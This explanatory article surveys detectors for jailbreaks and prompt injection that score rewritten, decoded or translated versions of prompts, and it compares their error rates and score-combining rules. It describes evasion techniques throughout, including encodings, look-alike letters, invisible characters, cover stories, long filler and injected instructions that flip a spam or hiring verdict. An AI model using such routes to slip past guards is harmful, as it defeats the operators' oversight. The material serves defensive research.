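# Detecting adversarial prompts by scoring transformed inputs and outputs

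## How the detector works and how its errors are counted

Companies train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and businesses that build on these models add their own restrictions. An adversarial prompt is an input written to get past such limits. Many operators therefore put a detector between the user and the model. The detector gives each prompt a risk score, and the system acts when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

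The simplest detectors score only the unaltered prompt. More elaborate ones make altered copies by decoding, translating, rewriting or trimming the text, then score the original and the copies and combine the results. The original and its copies are all called "versions" of the prompt. Some detectors do the same with the model's response, or compare the model's responses to different versions.

### One request through the pipeline

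*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to make bombs and adds that the work will happen in a safe laboratory, purely for science. This makes the request sound respectable, but the user is still asking for the same instructions. The paper's system, also called SRD-GUARD, processes such a prompt in a fixed sequence of steps.

A language model first rewrites the prompt five times. It is instructed to state the user's aim more directly, without adding a new aim or softening a harmful one. For example, one rewrite might simply ask for bomb-making instructions. Four smaller language models then rate the original prompt and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, which gives 24 ratings, and the system averages the four ratings of each version.

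To illustrate SRD-GUARD's rules with invented scores, suppose the original prompt averages 4.0 and its rewrites average 4.9, 5.2, 5.6, 6.1 and 6.4. SRD-GUARD blocks a prompt if the original or any rewrite reaches 6.0, so it blocks this request before it reaches the model. Based on the original's score alone, the system would have let the request through with a warning attached. If every version had scored below 3.0, it would have passed the original on unchanged.

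For prompts between those limits, the system calculates the score shift, which is the average score of the rewrites minus the original's score. If the shift is positive, the model receives the riskiest rewrite with a warning, because Wang and colleagues found that models refuse a harmful request more readily in its blunt form. As a result, a user whose context was genuine may get an answer to a cruder question than the one they asked. If the shift is zero or negative, the model receives the original with a warning. SRD-GUARD's aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one decision, thus uses both the highest score and the average.

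Other operators may prefer to have a person look at doubtful cases. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) treats an unsafe verdict as a "triage signal" and leaves it to the surrounding application to block, refuse or rewrite. An application could also hold the prompt for human review.

The last step is logging. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a detector for company chatbots developed with the toll-road operator Transurban, recommends that firms log and audit the detector's decisions. When a detector scores several versions of a text, a useful log entry includes each version and its score, the threshold in force and the action taken. Without the versions, nobody can later tell whether a wrongful block came from a bad score or from a rewrite that changed the text's meaning.

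### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections

A user can make a harmful request openly, for example by asking how to launder money. A jailbreak puts the same request in a form, such as role-play or a cipher, meant to get an answer from a model that would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the prompt contains the harmful request and the user wants the harmful answer.

In a prompt injection, text that the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that divert it from that task. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the weakness that attackers exploit as a failure to distinguish instructions from data. *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter built on a language model. The attacker appends to a lottery scam an instruction to judge some unrelated content instead. The model answers "Not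 spam", and the scam reaches its victim.

Neither that answer nor the injected instruction breaks a usage policy. A classifier for harmful content might flag the scam, but it would have nothing harmful to detect in another of their cases, where an injected prompt makes a hiring program answer "Hire him" whatever the résumé contains. To catch this, a detector has to look for instructions where only data belongs.

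Existing filters are built around different categories. According to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), Meta's Llama Guard learned from a list of harm categories such as violence and self-harm, while Meta's PromptGuard sorts prompts into benign, injection and jailbreak. A filter also has to receive the text it is meant to check. Oblakov and colleagues treat a retrieved document that never reaches their guard as out of scope, and an operator who screens only what users type also leaves retrieved documents unchecked.

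The gap matters because practitioners surveyed by the security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for the third year running in August 2026, despite few recorded incidents (*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, the JAILGUARD paper classes injection under "hijacking", and Oblakov and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to attempts to override the system's instructions wherever they come from. Comparing detection rates therefore requires checking what the test prompts were.

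### What a guard model returns

The component that does the scoring is usually a guard model, a classifier that rates text as safe or harmful. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) divides the field into discriminative classifiers, mostly from before the era of large language models, and generative guard models, which are language models tuned to write out a verdict. A classifier of the older type gives a number directly. With a generative guard, the detector can take a number from the raw scores, or logits, that the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" before it picks one. If these are s and u, the probability of "unsafe" between the two is

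p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)),

which exceeds 0.5 exactly when u is larger than s. Oblakov and colleagues use that boundary for their guard and did not calibrate it separately for Russian and English. A p of 0.7 is therefore a position on the guard's own scale, and nobody should take it for a 70% chance that the prompt is harmful.

A guard's score can be wrong if the logits are read at the wrong position. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Unread or Unenforced?* that one guard emits two line breaks before its verdict. When they read the logits at the first position, the guard appeared to block nothing, although it actually blocks almost everything. They now check in every run that the two verdict words hold nearly all the probability at the position they read.

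A score based only on the original text can mislead even when it is read correctly. Yang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught 81.64% of 1,879 unsafe prompts, but 57.48% after they applied ten jailbreak techniques to the same prompts. It caught only 2.55% of their held-out test prompts in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters and digits, although the model it protects may well be able to decode them.

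Disguises can be much less technical. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) missed some harmful requests placed inside elaborate fictional narratives, whose length seemed to dilute the signal of harm. In *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024) appended random strings to the test prompts given to an older classifier from Meta's researchers. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, fell from 70.5 to 47.2.

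Guards do not all fail on the same texts. In the tests for *Unread or Unenforced?*, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts written in full-width characters, the wide letterforms used in East Asian typesetting, while WildGuard blocked none. Neither blocked more than 2 in 100 under any genuine cipher. A guard may give such a text a low score because the harmful content never registered internally, or because it did register and the guard still returned "safe". For some of the prompts a guard passed, the researchers could recover the harmful content from its internal activations. When invisible characters were inserted between the letters, these cases made up about 8 of every 100 harmful prompts for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard. For the ciphers, the researchers could not tell which failure had occurred.

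The original prompt can also score too high. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of benign requests in clean text, but 26.2% of benign requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. A transformation that restores the text might correctly lower the score of these requests.

### Why altered versions may help

A transformation can raise a prompt's score by stripping away a disguise, which is the idea behind SRD-GUARD. Without the rewriting step, the share of attacks that failed to draw a harmful answer, across three attack methods, fell from 91.44% to 50.66% on a Llama model without safety training and from 100% to 64.52% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The approach assumes that the disguise hides a complete harmful request, that the rewriter can find it, and that the text it removes was only disguise. Wang and colleagues concede that a stated research purpose may be a genuine part of a legitimate request,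 and in that case removing it raises the score of an innocent prompt.

Alternatively, the change may break the attack. Many jailbreaks come from a long automated search or a carefully tuned template, and the JAILGUARD paper builds on the observation that small edits tend to spoil them. Its system sends edited copies of a prompt to the model and measures how much the responses differ. Responses to a benign prompt should stay much the same, while responses to a fragile attack may vary between compliance and refusal. The best configuration classified 86.14% of text inputs correctly, on a dataset of attacks that had worked against 2023 models.

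The detector depends on the attack being fragile. A jailbreak that survives rewording would draw the same harmful answer every time, and a detector that looks only for disagreement between answers would miss it. The JAILGUARD paper warns that its method may fail on unseen attacks.

Finally, a transformation can bring the text closer to the classifier's training data. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) calls the vulnerability to requests far from the safety training examples "mismatched generalization". Translation from Zulu is the clearest case, because a prompt in Zulu may not be a disguise. The same reasoning applies to encodings. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that its classifier represents encoded prompts much like benign content until a preprocessor decodes them. This approach assumes more about the tools than about the attacker: the system must recognise the language or encoding, the conversion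 must keep the meaning, and the classifier must be good at the plain version.

DecipherGuard combines such conversions with extra training of Llama Guard on jailbreak examples. Together they raised detection from 2.55% to 98.74% for Base64 and from 32.73% to 76.33% for Zulu. Over all ten techniques, however, adding decoding to extra training improved detection by less than two percentage points. Llama Guard caught 57.65% of the held-out jailbreaks without either change, 76.23% with decoding, 92.31% with extra training, and 94.05% with both.

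Two facts favour decoding. First, it addresses only three of the ten techniques, so if it had no effect on the other seven, its gain on those three averaged about 60 points. Second, the training examples shared their techniques and underlying requests with the test prompts, an advantage that a new attack would remove, though decoding is also weak against encodings it does not recognise.

Each of the three arguments is also weaker when the attacker knows what the detector does. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defence that transforms prompts, distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of the defence, attackers who know that one exists, and attackers who know its exact rule. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against unaware attackers.

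### Counting the errors

Oblakov and colleagues report the error counts for HiveTraceGuard-Pro on a set of Russian requests with altered spelling, layout or wording, which they had also used during development. The full table follows from those counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts | 2,402 | 354 | 2,756 |
| Benign prompts | 475 | 3,124 | 3,599 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, here 2,402 of 2,756, or 87.2%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 475 of 3,599, or 13.2%. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never increase it. The share of flagged prompts that are harmful depends on both rates and on how common harmful prompts are in the traffic.

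A true-positive rate means little by itself, because a detector that flags everything scores 100%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about tests that send only harmful prompts to a model, and proposes measuring the "harm gap", the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on benign ones. The equivalent gap for the flags in the table is 74 percentage points. The gap can also be negative, as it was when WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts written with combining marks (accents and similar signs added to letters) and 45 of 100 benign prompts in ordinary text.

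"Defence success rate" has two meanings. Yang and colleagues use it for the share of attacks that their guard flags, which is a true-positive rate. In the SRD-GUARD results, it is the share of attacks that fail to produce harmful output, so the model's own refusals count as successes for the defence.

Over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request, can likewise come from either the model or the defence. With SRD-GUARD in place, the two models refused 8% and 12% of 300 benign prompts chosen because they look harmful. The defence accounted for only 2.33 and 2 percentage points of those rates, so most of the refusals would have happened without it. A false positive does not cause a refusal if the system only attaches a warning and the model still answers.

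The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, describes a detector without fixing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC can't be calculated from the table above alone because it requires every prompt's score.

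A detector with a high AUROC can still miss every attack at the false-positive rate an operator can tolerate. If 20 of 1,000 benign prompts score above every attack and the other 980 score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.98. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of benign prompts must set the threshold above at least ten of those 20, which puts it above every attack, so the detector catches none. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found milder cases in real detectors, which had high AUROC but detected particular kinds of jailbreak poorly. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate for each kind of attack at a stated low false-positive rate, and keeping AUROC as a secondary measure.

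## Choosing how to transform the prompt

Each transformation works against only certain disguises, and all of them alter innocent prompts too. Replacing characters using a table takes the least compute and almost no time. Translating or rewriting a prompt requires a call to a language model for every version. Random edits and deletions are easy to make, but the guard then has to score many copies.

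### Repairing characters and spacing

Some disguises change a prompt's characters but leave it looking normal or nearly normal. They include homoglyphs, which are letters from different alphabets that look alike, and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. A guard processes text in short chunks called tokens, and an unexpected character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

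Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code number, defines procedures that merge some variants. *Data interference* (2025) explains that canonically equivalent characters should always look the same, while "compatibility" equivalents share a meaning but may look different. One procedure, NFKC, merges both kinds. It turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, so it would have restored the full-width prompts that WildGuard let through. But it doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", which Unicode treats as a different letter from the Latin "a". In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), NFKC had no effect on a homoglyph attack, and the researchers had to add a lookup table of common look-alikes.

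*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested such repairs on nine detectors of AI-written text. The detectors look for machine authorship rather than harm, but they fail on the same characters. Inserting zero-width characters into human writing made one detector flag 98.5% of it as machine-written, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Removing the invisible characters, replacing look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs and applying NFKC lowered the rate to 1.0%.

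A bigger table, Unicode's own list of confusable characters, worked less well than the small one, even though it removed 98.0% of the substituted letters and the small table removed 61.8%. The Unicode list failed to restore detection, and it caused false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, while the small table caused them for none. The list probably does damage because it also changes ordinary characters, such as converting "m" to "rn". This helps when comparing two web addresses, but it garbles running text.

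In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) measured how character repair affects a safety classifier of the same name, which sorts Polish text into five categories of harm. They disguised 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the classifier with and without a repair step. Look-alike letters lowered macro F1, the average of the five categories' F1 scores, from 0.496 to 0.477 and changed 5.5% of the predictions. Converting the letters back to their Latin forms returned macro F1 to 0.496 and left no predictions changed.

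Undoing look-alike letters gained little because they had done little damage, probably because Baszta's training data included them. Repeated characters, which were not among its training disguises, cut macro F1 to 0.296, and collapsing the repeats raised it to 0.476. Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop" because they reversed changes they had made themselves. The results therefore apply to disguises they can generate, and an attacker who knows the repair step may find others. All 520 prompts are harmful, so the test also doesn't measure how often the repair causes false alarms.

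Lowercasing a prompt is a simple repair that can prevent many errors. Oblakov and colleagues made disguised copies of about 450 benign and 345 harmful Russian requests. The detector HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of the benign originals and missed 4.1% of the harmful ones. With random capitals, it flagged 19.3% and missed 13.6%. With the same requests in lower case, it flagged 3.3% and missed 4.6%. Lowercasing a randomly capitalized prompt produces the lower-case copy, so doing this before scoring would have avoided nearly all of the increase in errors. Similarly, if a detector recognizes that a prompt was typed in the wrong keyboard layout, mapping the keys back to the right characters could help.

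These repairs can also spoil legitimate text. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105. Folding Cyrillic look-alikes in a Russian sentence leaves words that mix two alphabets, so it makes sense to fold only words that already mix them. The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another system for detecting AI-written text, strips accents and removes every invisible formatting character, but Polish needs its accents and Persian spelling uses one of those characters. Baszta's repair step does not restore missing accents, and it leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

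### Decoding

Character tables can't decode a request in Base64 or URL encoding, so a program has to do it. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make payments, the input scanner detected look-alike letters, invisible characters and full-width text. It missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding and would need a decoding step for each. The tests did not cover nested encodings, where decoding once reveals another encoded string.

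Decoding takes very little computing time, but it is hard to tell which strings to decode. The word "test", for example, is valid Base64 but decodes to three meaningless bytes. A detector should decode only strings long enough to carry a request, and keep the result only if it is readable. It should also decode before lowercasing the text, because Base64 is case-sensitive. Developers have good reasons to paste encoded keys, images and configuration files, and a guard trained on ordinary prose may wrongly flag the decoded contents.

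### Reading a disguise and judging the message

Restoring the text helps only if the guard then judges it correctly. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished errors in restoration from errors in judgment, using harmful and harmless Chinese texts. They split characters into their visible components or swapped parts for similar symbols from other scripts. People shown the altered characters one at a time, without context, recovered 99% of them. The researchers then asked 12 language models to copy out the visible text, restore the original message and label it as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context, and noted the step where each response first went wrong.

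The first error came at copying in 16.7% to 33.8% of responses, at restoring the message in 9.6% to 14.6%, and at labeling the restored message in 26.5% to 38.9%, depending on how strictly the texts were compared. Some of the labeling errors were not caused by the disguise, so a better decoder would not fix them. On a balanced subset, the models matched the reference labels only about 65% of the time even when the text was unaltered.

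Telling the models to expect disguised characters helped little. When symbols from other scripts replaced parts of the characters, 76.2% of the labels that had been right on the original text stayed right without the warning, and 77.6% did with it. Across all tests, the share of non-harmful texts that the models labelled as harmful also rose by 4.7 percentage points when the text was disguised.

### Translating

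Translating prompts into English is meant to help guards trained mostly on English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available guard, reports that early tests found far more misses on translated harmful prompts than on English ones. Translating each prompt requires an extra model call and delays the guard.

Translation can change a prompt's tone. HaloGuard's developers translated their training prompts from English into other languages and found that models tend to turn terse requests into polished sentences and replace slang with neutral wording. They therefore had the translator identify each prompt's tone and register first, then preserve them. If a detector translates prompts, the same drift could make a threat sound milder. An overly literal translation can instead make a harmless phrase sound violent, as when the German "Hals- und Beinbruch", a wish for good luck, becomes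 "broken neck and leg".

Alternatively, the guard can read the original language. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, describes four guard models tested on 133 languages, with a fast mode that takes about 50 milliseconds per check. In a slower mode that writes out its reasoning, all four scored at least 94% F1 on the team's own tests. The largest scored 91.29% on examples adapted from public benchmarks. The guards look for prompt injection, malicious code and other threats to AI agents. They don't check for topics such as violence and drugs, so an operator worried about those would need another guard or a translator.

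### Paraphrasing and stating the goal

Paraphrasing the prompt might help when a harmful request is disguised by its wording and not by unusual characters. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 30.7% of harmful requests after they were rewritten informally, more than under any other disguise in the test, and no character table could undo that rewriting. Oblakov and colleagues did not test whether paraphrasing the requests back into plain Russian would help.

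Results from AI-text detection suggest that paraphrased prompts need their own threshold. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing machine-written text raised AUROC for five of their nine detectors. But at a threshold set for 1% false alarms on unaltered human writing, all nine caught fewer of the machine-written texts after paraphrasing. The paraphrasing model had added its own style to the text. An operator who scores paraphrases should therefore measure false alarms on paraphrased benign prompts as well as on the originals.

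Rewriting a prompt to state its goal, as SRD-GUARD does, can also remove role-play, claimed authority or an invented research purpose, if the model identifies the goal.

Describing the intent behind a prompt is hard even for people. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had annotators describe the user's intent in one sentence for 1,275 prompts that had been difficult for other classifiers. Where several people described the same prompt, their sentences had an average similarity of 0.62, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, scored 0.50 against the human ones. A detector that uses a single rewrite by a small model therefore depends on one interpretation of an ambiguous prompt.

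The rewriter's instructions also matter. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang et al., 2025) describes a guard that rewrites borderline requests to remove harmful intent before the main model answers them. This may give the user a helpful answer instead of a refusal, but a detector that scored only the rewritten request would lose the evidence it needs. An instruction to state the aim bluntly can also remove a genuine purpose. For example, if a nurse asks which drugs are lethal in order to lock them away, the rewrite may only ask for a list of lethal drugs.

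### Checking that the meaning survived

A guard can score a failed rewrite of a prompt without detecting the failure. The rewrite may be a refusal, a loop of repeated words, or fluent text with a different meaning. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a check for each of these problems in its translated training data, and a live detector could use the same checks.

To find refusals, the developers compare each output with 16 typical refusal phrases using embeddings, which represent texts numerically so that similar meanings are close together. They drop any output with a similarity above 0.72, a threshold between the scores for genuine translations (0.40 to 0.61) and refusals (0.85 to 0.95). A simpler filter that searched for English phrases had missed a refusal in Swahili. To remove loops, they drop longer outputs that have few distinct words or contain the same pair of words at least four times.

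Changes in meaning are harder to catch. A second model compares the translation of each harmful prompt with its source, and rejects the translation if it makes the request milder or vaguer, or only summarizes it. In a pilot with Amharic, this verifier rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The developers turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so translations for these languages get the fewest checks even though they are the least reliable.

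Ferrao and colleagues had milder trouble with a model that judged whether a stated intent was faithful to the prompt. It was supposed to reject any intent that left out a safety-critical detail, contradicted the prompt or misstated the user's goal. It agreed with an expert on 74% of 100 examples, while a second person agreed with the expert on 80%. Scoring the similarity between the original and the rewrite takes less compute, but a sentence and its negation can score as very similar.

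The rewriting model also reads the attacker's text and may refuse to process it. When Górski and colleagues asked a commercial model to write 200 self-harm prompts for Baszta's training, its content filter blocked all but 14. A guard will probably give a refusal a low score because the text is polite and harmless, so averaging in that score would make an attack look safer. The detector should discard the refusal and use the remaining versions. If it counted refusals as proof of harm, it would also flag harmless prompts that the rewriter wrongly refuses.

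The attacker's text may also mislead the model that rewrites the prompt. Even without an attacker, some of HaloGuard's translation models translated their instructions instead of the text. An attacker could try to exploit this kind of error to make the rewriter produce something innocent. Scoring the original alongside the rewrites limits the damage, as long as a low score for a rewrite cannot cancel out a high score for the original.

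### Small edits, deletions and windows

JAILGUARD counters fragile attacks by making small random edits to the prompt, such as inserting or replacing a few characters. If a guard scores the edited copies directly, each copy requires another guard call, and the edits may reduce the guard's accuracy as much as they disrupt the attack.

In tests of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, randomly inserting symbols raised its false-positive rate from 5.3% to 8.4% and its share of missed harmful requests from 4.1% to 9.9%. Randomly replacing symbols raised these rates to 12.7% and 12.2%. Oblakov and colleagues tested these edits as ways to disguise requests, but a defender who made the same edits to plain requests would give the guard the same texts. Random edits are especially risky where changing one character can change the meaning, as in a dosage or a line of code.

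Deleting parts of a prompt can remove an adversarial string or some of the filler around a request. The erase-and-check method, for instance, scores what remains after such deletions. But deletion can also remove a "not" or the sentence that explains why someone is asking.

Splitting is mainly useful for long inputs. In one probe by Oblakov and colleagues, HiveTraceGuard-Pro labelled a harmful request as safe when it sat under about 80,000 tokens of filler. HaloGuard can divide a long input into overlapping windows, score each one and flag the whole input if any window is unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048 tokens, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes. If the detector instead cut the input to a fixed length, an attacker could place the request in the discarded part.

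The overlap protects a request that would otherwise be split across a boundary, but it does not help if the attacker spreads the pieces so far apart that no window contains enough of them. Windows can also separate benign text from its context. A paragraph of threats may look harmful when the news report that quotes it is in the next window. Because of the delay, HaloGuard's developers intend the method mainly for monitoring that runs separately from the live conversation.

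### Training on disguised examples instead

The guard can also learn to recognize disguised requests directly. This moves the extra computation from each request to training, which took eight hours on two H100 processors for HaloGuard's smaller version. However, the guard may learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

In an early design, HaloGuard's developers translated only the harmful examples, and the guard rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. They fixed this by translating both harmful and benign examples into each of 46 languages.

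They treat other disguises the same way. For each kind of harmful request, they write a benign counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the intent. They then put both kinds of prompt in the same wrappers, such as role-play, claimed authorization, code blocks and encodings. Since each wrapper appears with both labels, the guard can't use it to predict the label and has to use the request inside. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard flagged 4.3% of benign prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Those figures reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't isolate the effect of the matched wrappers.

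HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training suggests that matched examples are not enough on their own. Its developers applied eight disguises to both harmful and benign text and gave the guard no repair step. Over six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, the guard repeatedly either caught more disguised harm but raised more false alarms on disguised benign requests, or raised fewer false alarms but missed more harm. They kept the model at 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better.

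The guard was also sensitive to small mismatches between its training and test examples. An earlier build missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, partly because the training examples mapped a few letters differently from the test. After the developers made the letter mappings match and rebalanced the data, the final build missed 12.5%.

Training a detector and repairing prompts work well together if the operator repairs only the live input. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that repairing the training text removed the disguised examples the detector was supposed to learn from. The final detector trains on raw text and repairs each input just before scoring it.

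Unusual writing by itself is poor evidence of harm. In the ethics section of *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang and colleagues warn against blocking text just because it looks odd, since people also write in dialect, mix scripts and play with typography. The table below lists, for each transformation, the benign text most likely to trigger a false alarm.

| Disguise | Transformation | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
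| Look-alike letters | Small look-alike table | Russian or Greek words left in mixed alphabets |
| Full-width or styled letters | NFKC | Formulas that lose their superscripts |
| Invisible characters | Removal | Persian words that need them |
| Extra spaces, repeated letters or odd capitals | Collapsing and lowercasing | Code, acronyms and part numbers |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Mapping keys back | Mixed-language text that the map garbles |
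| Base64 or URL encoding | Decoding | Pasted keys, files or strings that decode to nonsense |
| Language the guard handles poorly | Translation | Idioms translated word for word |
| Slang or unusual phrasing | Paraphrase | Jokes and figures of speech taken literally |
| Cover story | Direct statement of the goal | Research, fiction or safety work stripped of its purpose |
| Exact string found by automated search | Random small edits | Dosages, code and very short prompts |
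| Added text or long filler | Deletion or overlapping windows | Quotations and warnings cut off from their context |

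## Combining the scores of several versions

After a guard has scored the original prompt and its altered versions, the detector has to combine the scores into one decision. Let s₀ be the original's score and s₁ to sₖ the scores of the k altered versions, with a higher score meaning more risk. Most detectors use one of the rules below or a mixture of them.

| Rule | Formula | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
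| Mean | (s₀ + s₁ + … + sₖ) / (k + 1) | Converting text into a form the guard knows, if most versions convert it well |
| Maximum | largest of s₀, s₁, …, sₖ | Removing a disguise or converting text, even if only one version succeeds |
| Majority vote | flag if more than half of the k + 1 scores reach a threshold | Breaking a fragile attack, if most edits break it |
| Spread | largest score minus smallest | Breaking a fragile attack, if only some edits break it |
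| Score shift | (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k − s₀ | Removing a disguise, if most versions remove it |

The rules differ mainly in how many versions have to expose the request. Suppose a harmful prompt is in Base64 and the detector tries five transformations, but only decoding exposes the request. If the decoded version scores 9 out of 10 and the original and the other four transformed versions each score 1, the maximum is 9 but the mean is only 2.3. A majority vote misses the prompt because only one of the six scores is high, and the score shift is only 1.6.

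The mean works better when all versions carry the same meaning and their scores differ mostly because the guard makes errors, as with several translations of one Zulu prompt. Averaging then cancels some of the errors. But the result depends on the scale of the scores. If three versions have probabilities of 0.95, 0.25 and 0.25, their mean is 0.48, just below a threshold of 0.5. If the detector instead averages the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and converts the result back to a probability, it gets 0.56 and flags the prompt. A maximum or a vote gives the same decision on either scale.

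The next table applies all five rules to invented scores for two prompts. In one, a user asks for dialogue in which a character in a novel explains how to move stolen money past a bank's checks. In the other, a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux server, and the rewrites say "stop" instead of "kill".

| | Stolen money | Frozen process |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Five rewrites | 4.6, 5.1, 5.4, 5.5, 5.9 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3 |
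| Mean of all six | 4.95 | 2.1 |
| Maximum | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Scores of 5 or more | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Spread | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Score shift | +2.1 | −1.8 |

The harmless request looks slightly riskier when only the original versions are scored. Four of the rules rank the two prompts correctly by a clear margin. The spread of the scores hardly separates them because it ignores whether the scores rose or fell.

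### Difference scores and feature squeezing

An early detector built on differences between versions comes from image classification. Attackers can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels slightly. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed simplifying a copy of each image, either by reducing the number of color levels or by smoothing out differences between neighboring pixels. The classifier then processes both the original x and the simplified copy x′, and returns a list of probabilities for each, one per possible label. The detector adds up the absolute differences:

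score = Σⱼ |gⱼ(x) − gⱼ(x′)|,

where gⱼ is the probability of label j. The score is 0 if the two lists agree completely and 2 if the classifier is certain of a different label each time. An ordinary image should get nearly the same probabilities after simplification, while an attack that depends on exact pixel values should lose its effect. This is the fragile-attack argument that JAILGUARD later applied to prompts.

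Xu and colleagues combined several simplification methods by using the largest difference as the score, because they assumed each method would work against different attacks. At thresholds meant to flag about 5% of legitimate images, the combined detector caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on two sets of color photographs. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence.

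Xu and colleagues also noted a drawback of taking the maximum, since for a legitimate image it selects the score from whichever method damages the image most. On one of the photograph sets, color reduction alone needed a threshold of 0.33, while smoothing alone needed 1.13 because it disturbed legitimate images more. The combined detector used a single threshold of 1.14, so a difference that appeared only under color reduction had to be more than three times as large to be flagged. Xu and colleagues suggested a separate threshold for each method as future work. A prompt detector has the same problem if, for example, translation raises the scores of benign prompts more than lowercasing does. Subtracting each transformation's typical score on benign prompts before taking the maximum would help.

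Attackers who knew about the defence soon beat it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) searched for images that would fool the classifier while keeping the difference score low, and they succeeded for every image they tried. On the color photographs, the attack images scored 0.168 on average, lower than the 0.225 of the unaltered originals, so the attacks appeared more normal than the originals by the detector's own measure.

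Xu and colleagues then ran this attack against a newer detector for handwritten digits, with a threshold about a hundred times lower. The attack succeeded 68% of the time, but only 1% when they capped how far each pixel could change. Without the cap, randomly varying the cutoff used in color reduction lowered the success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for several possible cutoffs raised it to 46.5%.

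Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, beat the detector with existing attacks that were not designed for it. They made the attacks stronger, for instance by requiring the classifier to be more confident in the wrong label. Against the thresholds Xu and colleagues had used, their strongest attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on digits and 100% of the time on photographs. The classifier tends to repeat a confident error on the simplified input, so the two lists of probabilities agree and the score stays low.

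These success rates don't carry over directly to prompts, since the attackers had full access to the classifier and could adjust pixels by tiny amounts. But a difference score has the same weakness with prompts, because it measures instability, and a harmful prompt that gets the same wrong score in every version has a difference of zero. Using the difference alongside the scores themselves is therefore safer.

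### SRD-GUARD's rule and its results

SRD-GUARD follows this advice by using the maximum first and the score shift only for doubtful cases. It blocks a prompt if any version's average score across the four scorers reaches 6.0, and passes it unchanged if every version's average is below 3.0.

Suppose the four scorers gave the riskiest rewrite of the stolen-money prompt in the table 7.5, 6.0, 5.6 and 4.5. The average is 5.9, so SRD-GUARD does not block the prompt, although two scorers rated this version at 6.0 or above. The original and all the rewrites score above 3.0, so the prompt doesn't pass unchanged either. Because the score shift is +2.1, SRD-GUARD sends the riskiest rewrite to the model with a warning, and whether the user gets the instructions depends on the model's response.

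The original version of the frozen-process prompt scores 3.6, which is too high to pass unconditionally. The score shift is −1.8, so the model receives the user's own words with a warning and will presumably answer. If the original had scored 2.9, the prompt would have passed without a warning.

On the Llama model without safety training, rewriting raised average defence success from 50.66% to 91.44%. It did not appear to make the system worse for ordinary users, since with rewriting the system refused 8% of benign prompts that look harmful, compared with 8.47% without it. Wang and colleagues compared this with Intention Analysis, a defence that identifies the purpose of a request before the model answers. It averaged 84.6% on the same attacks and refused 45.67% of the benign prompts.

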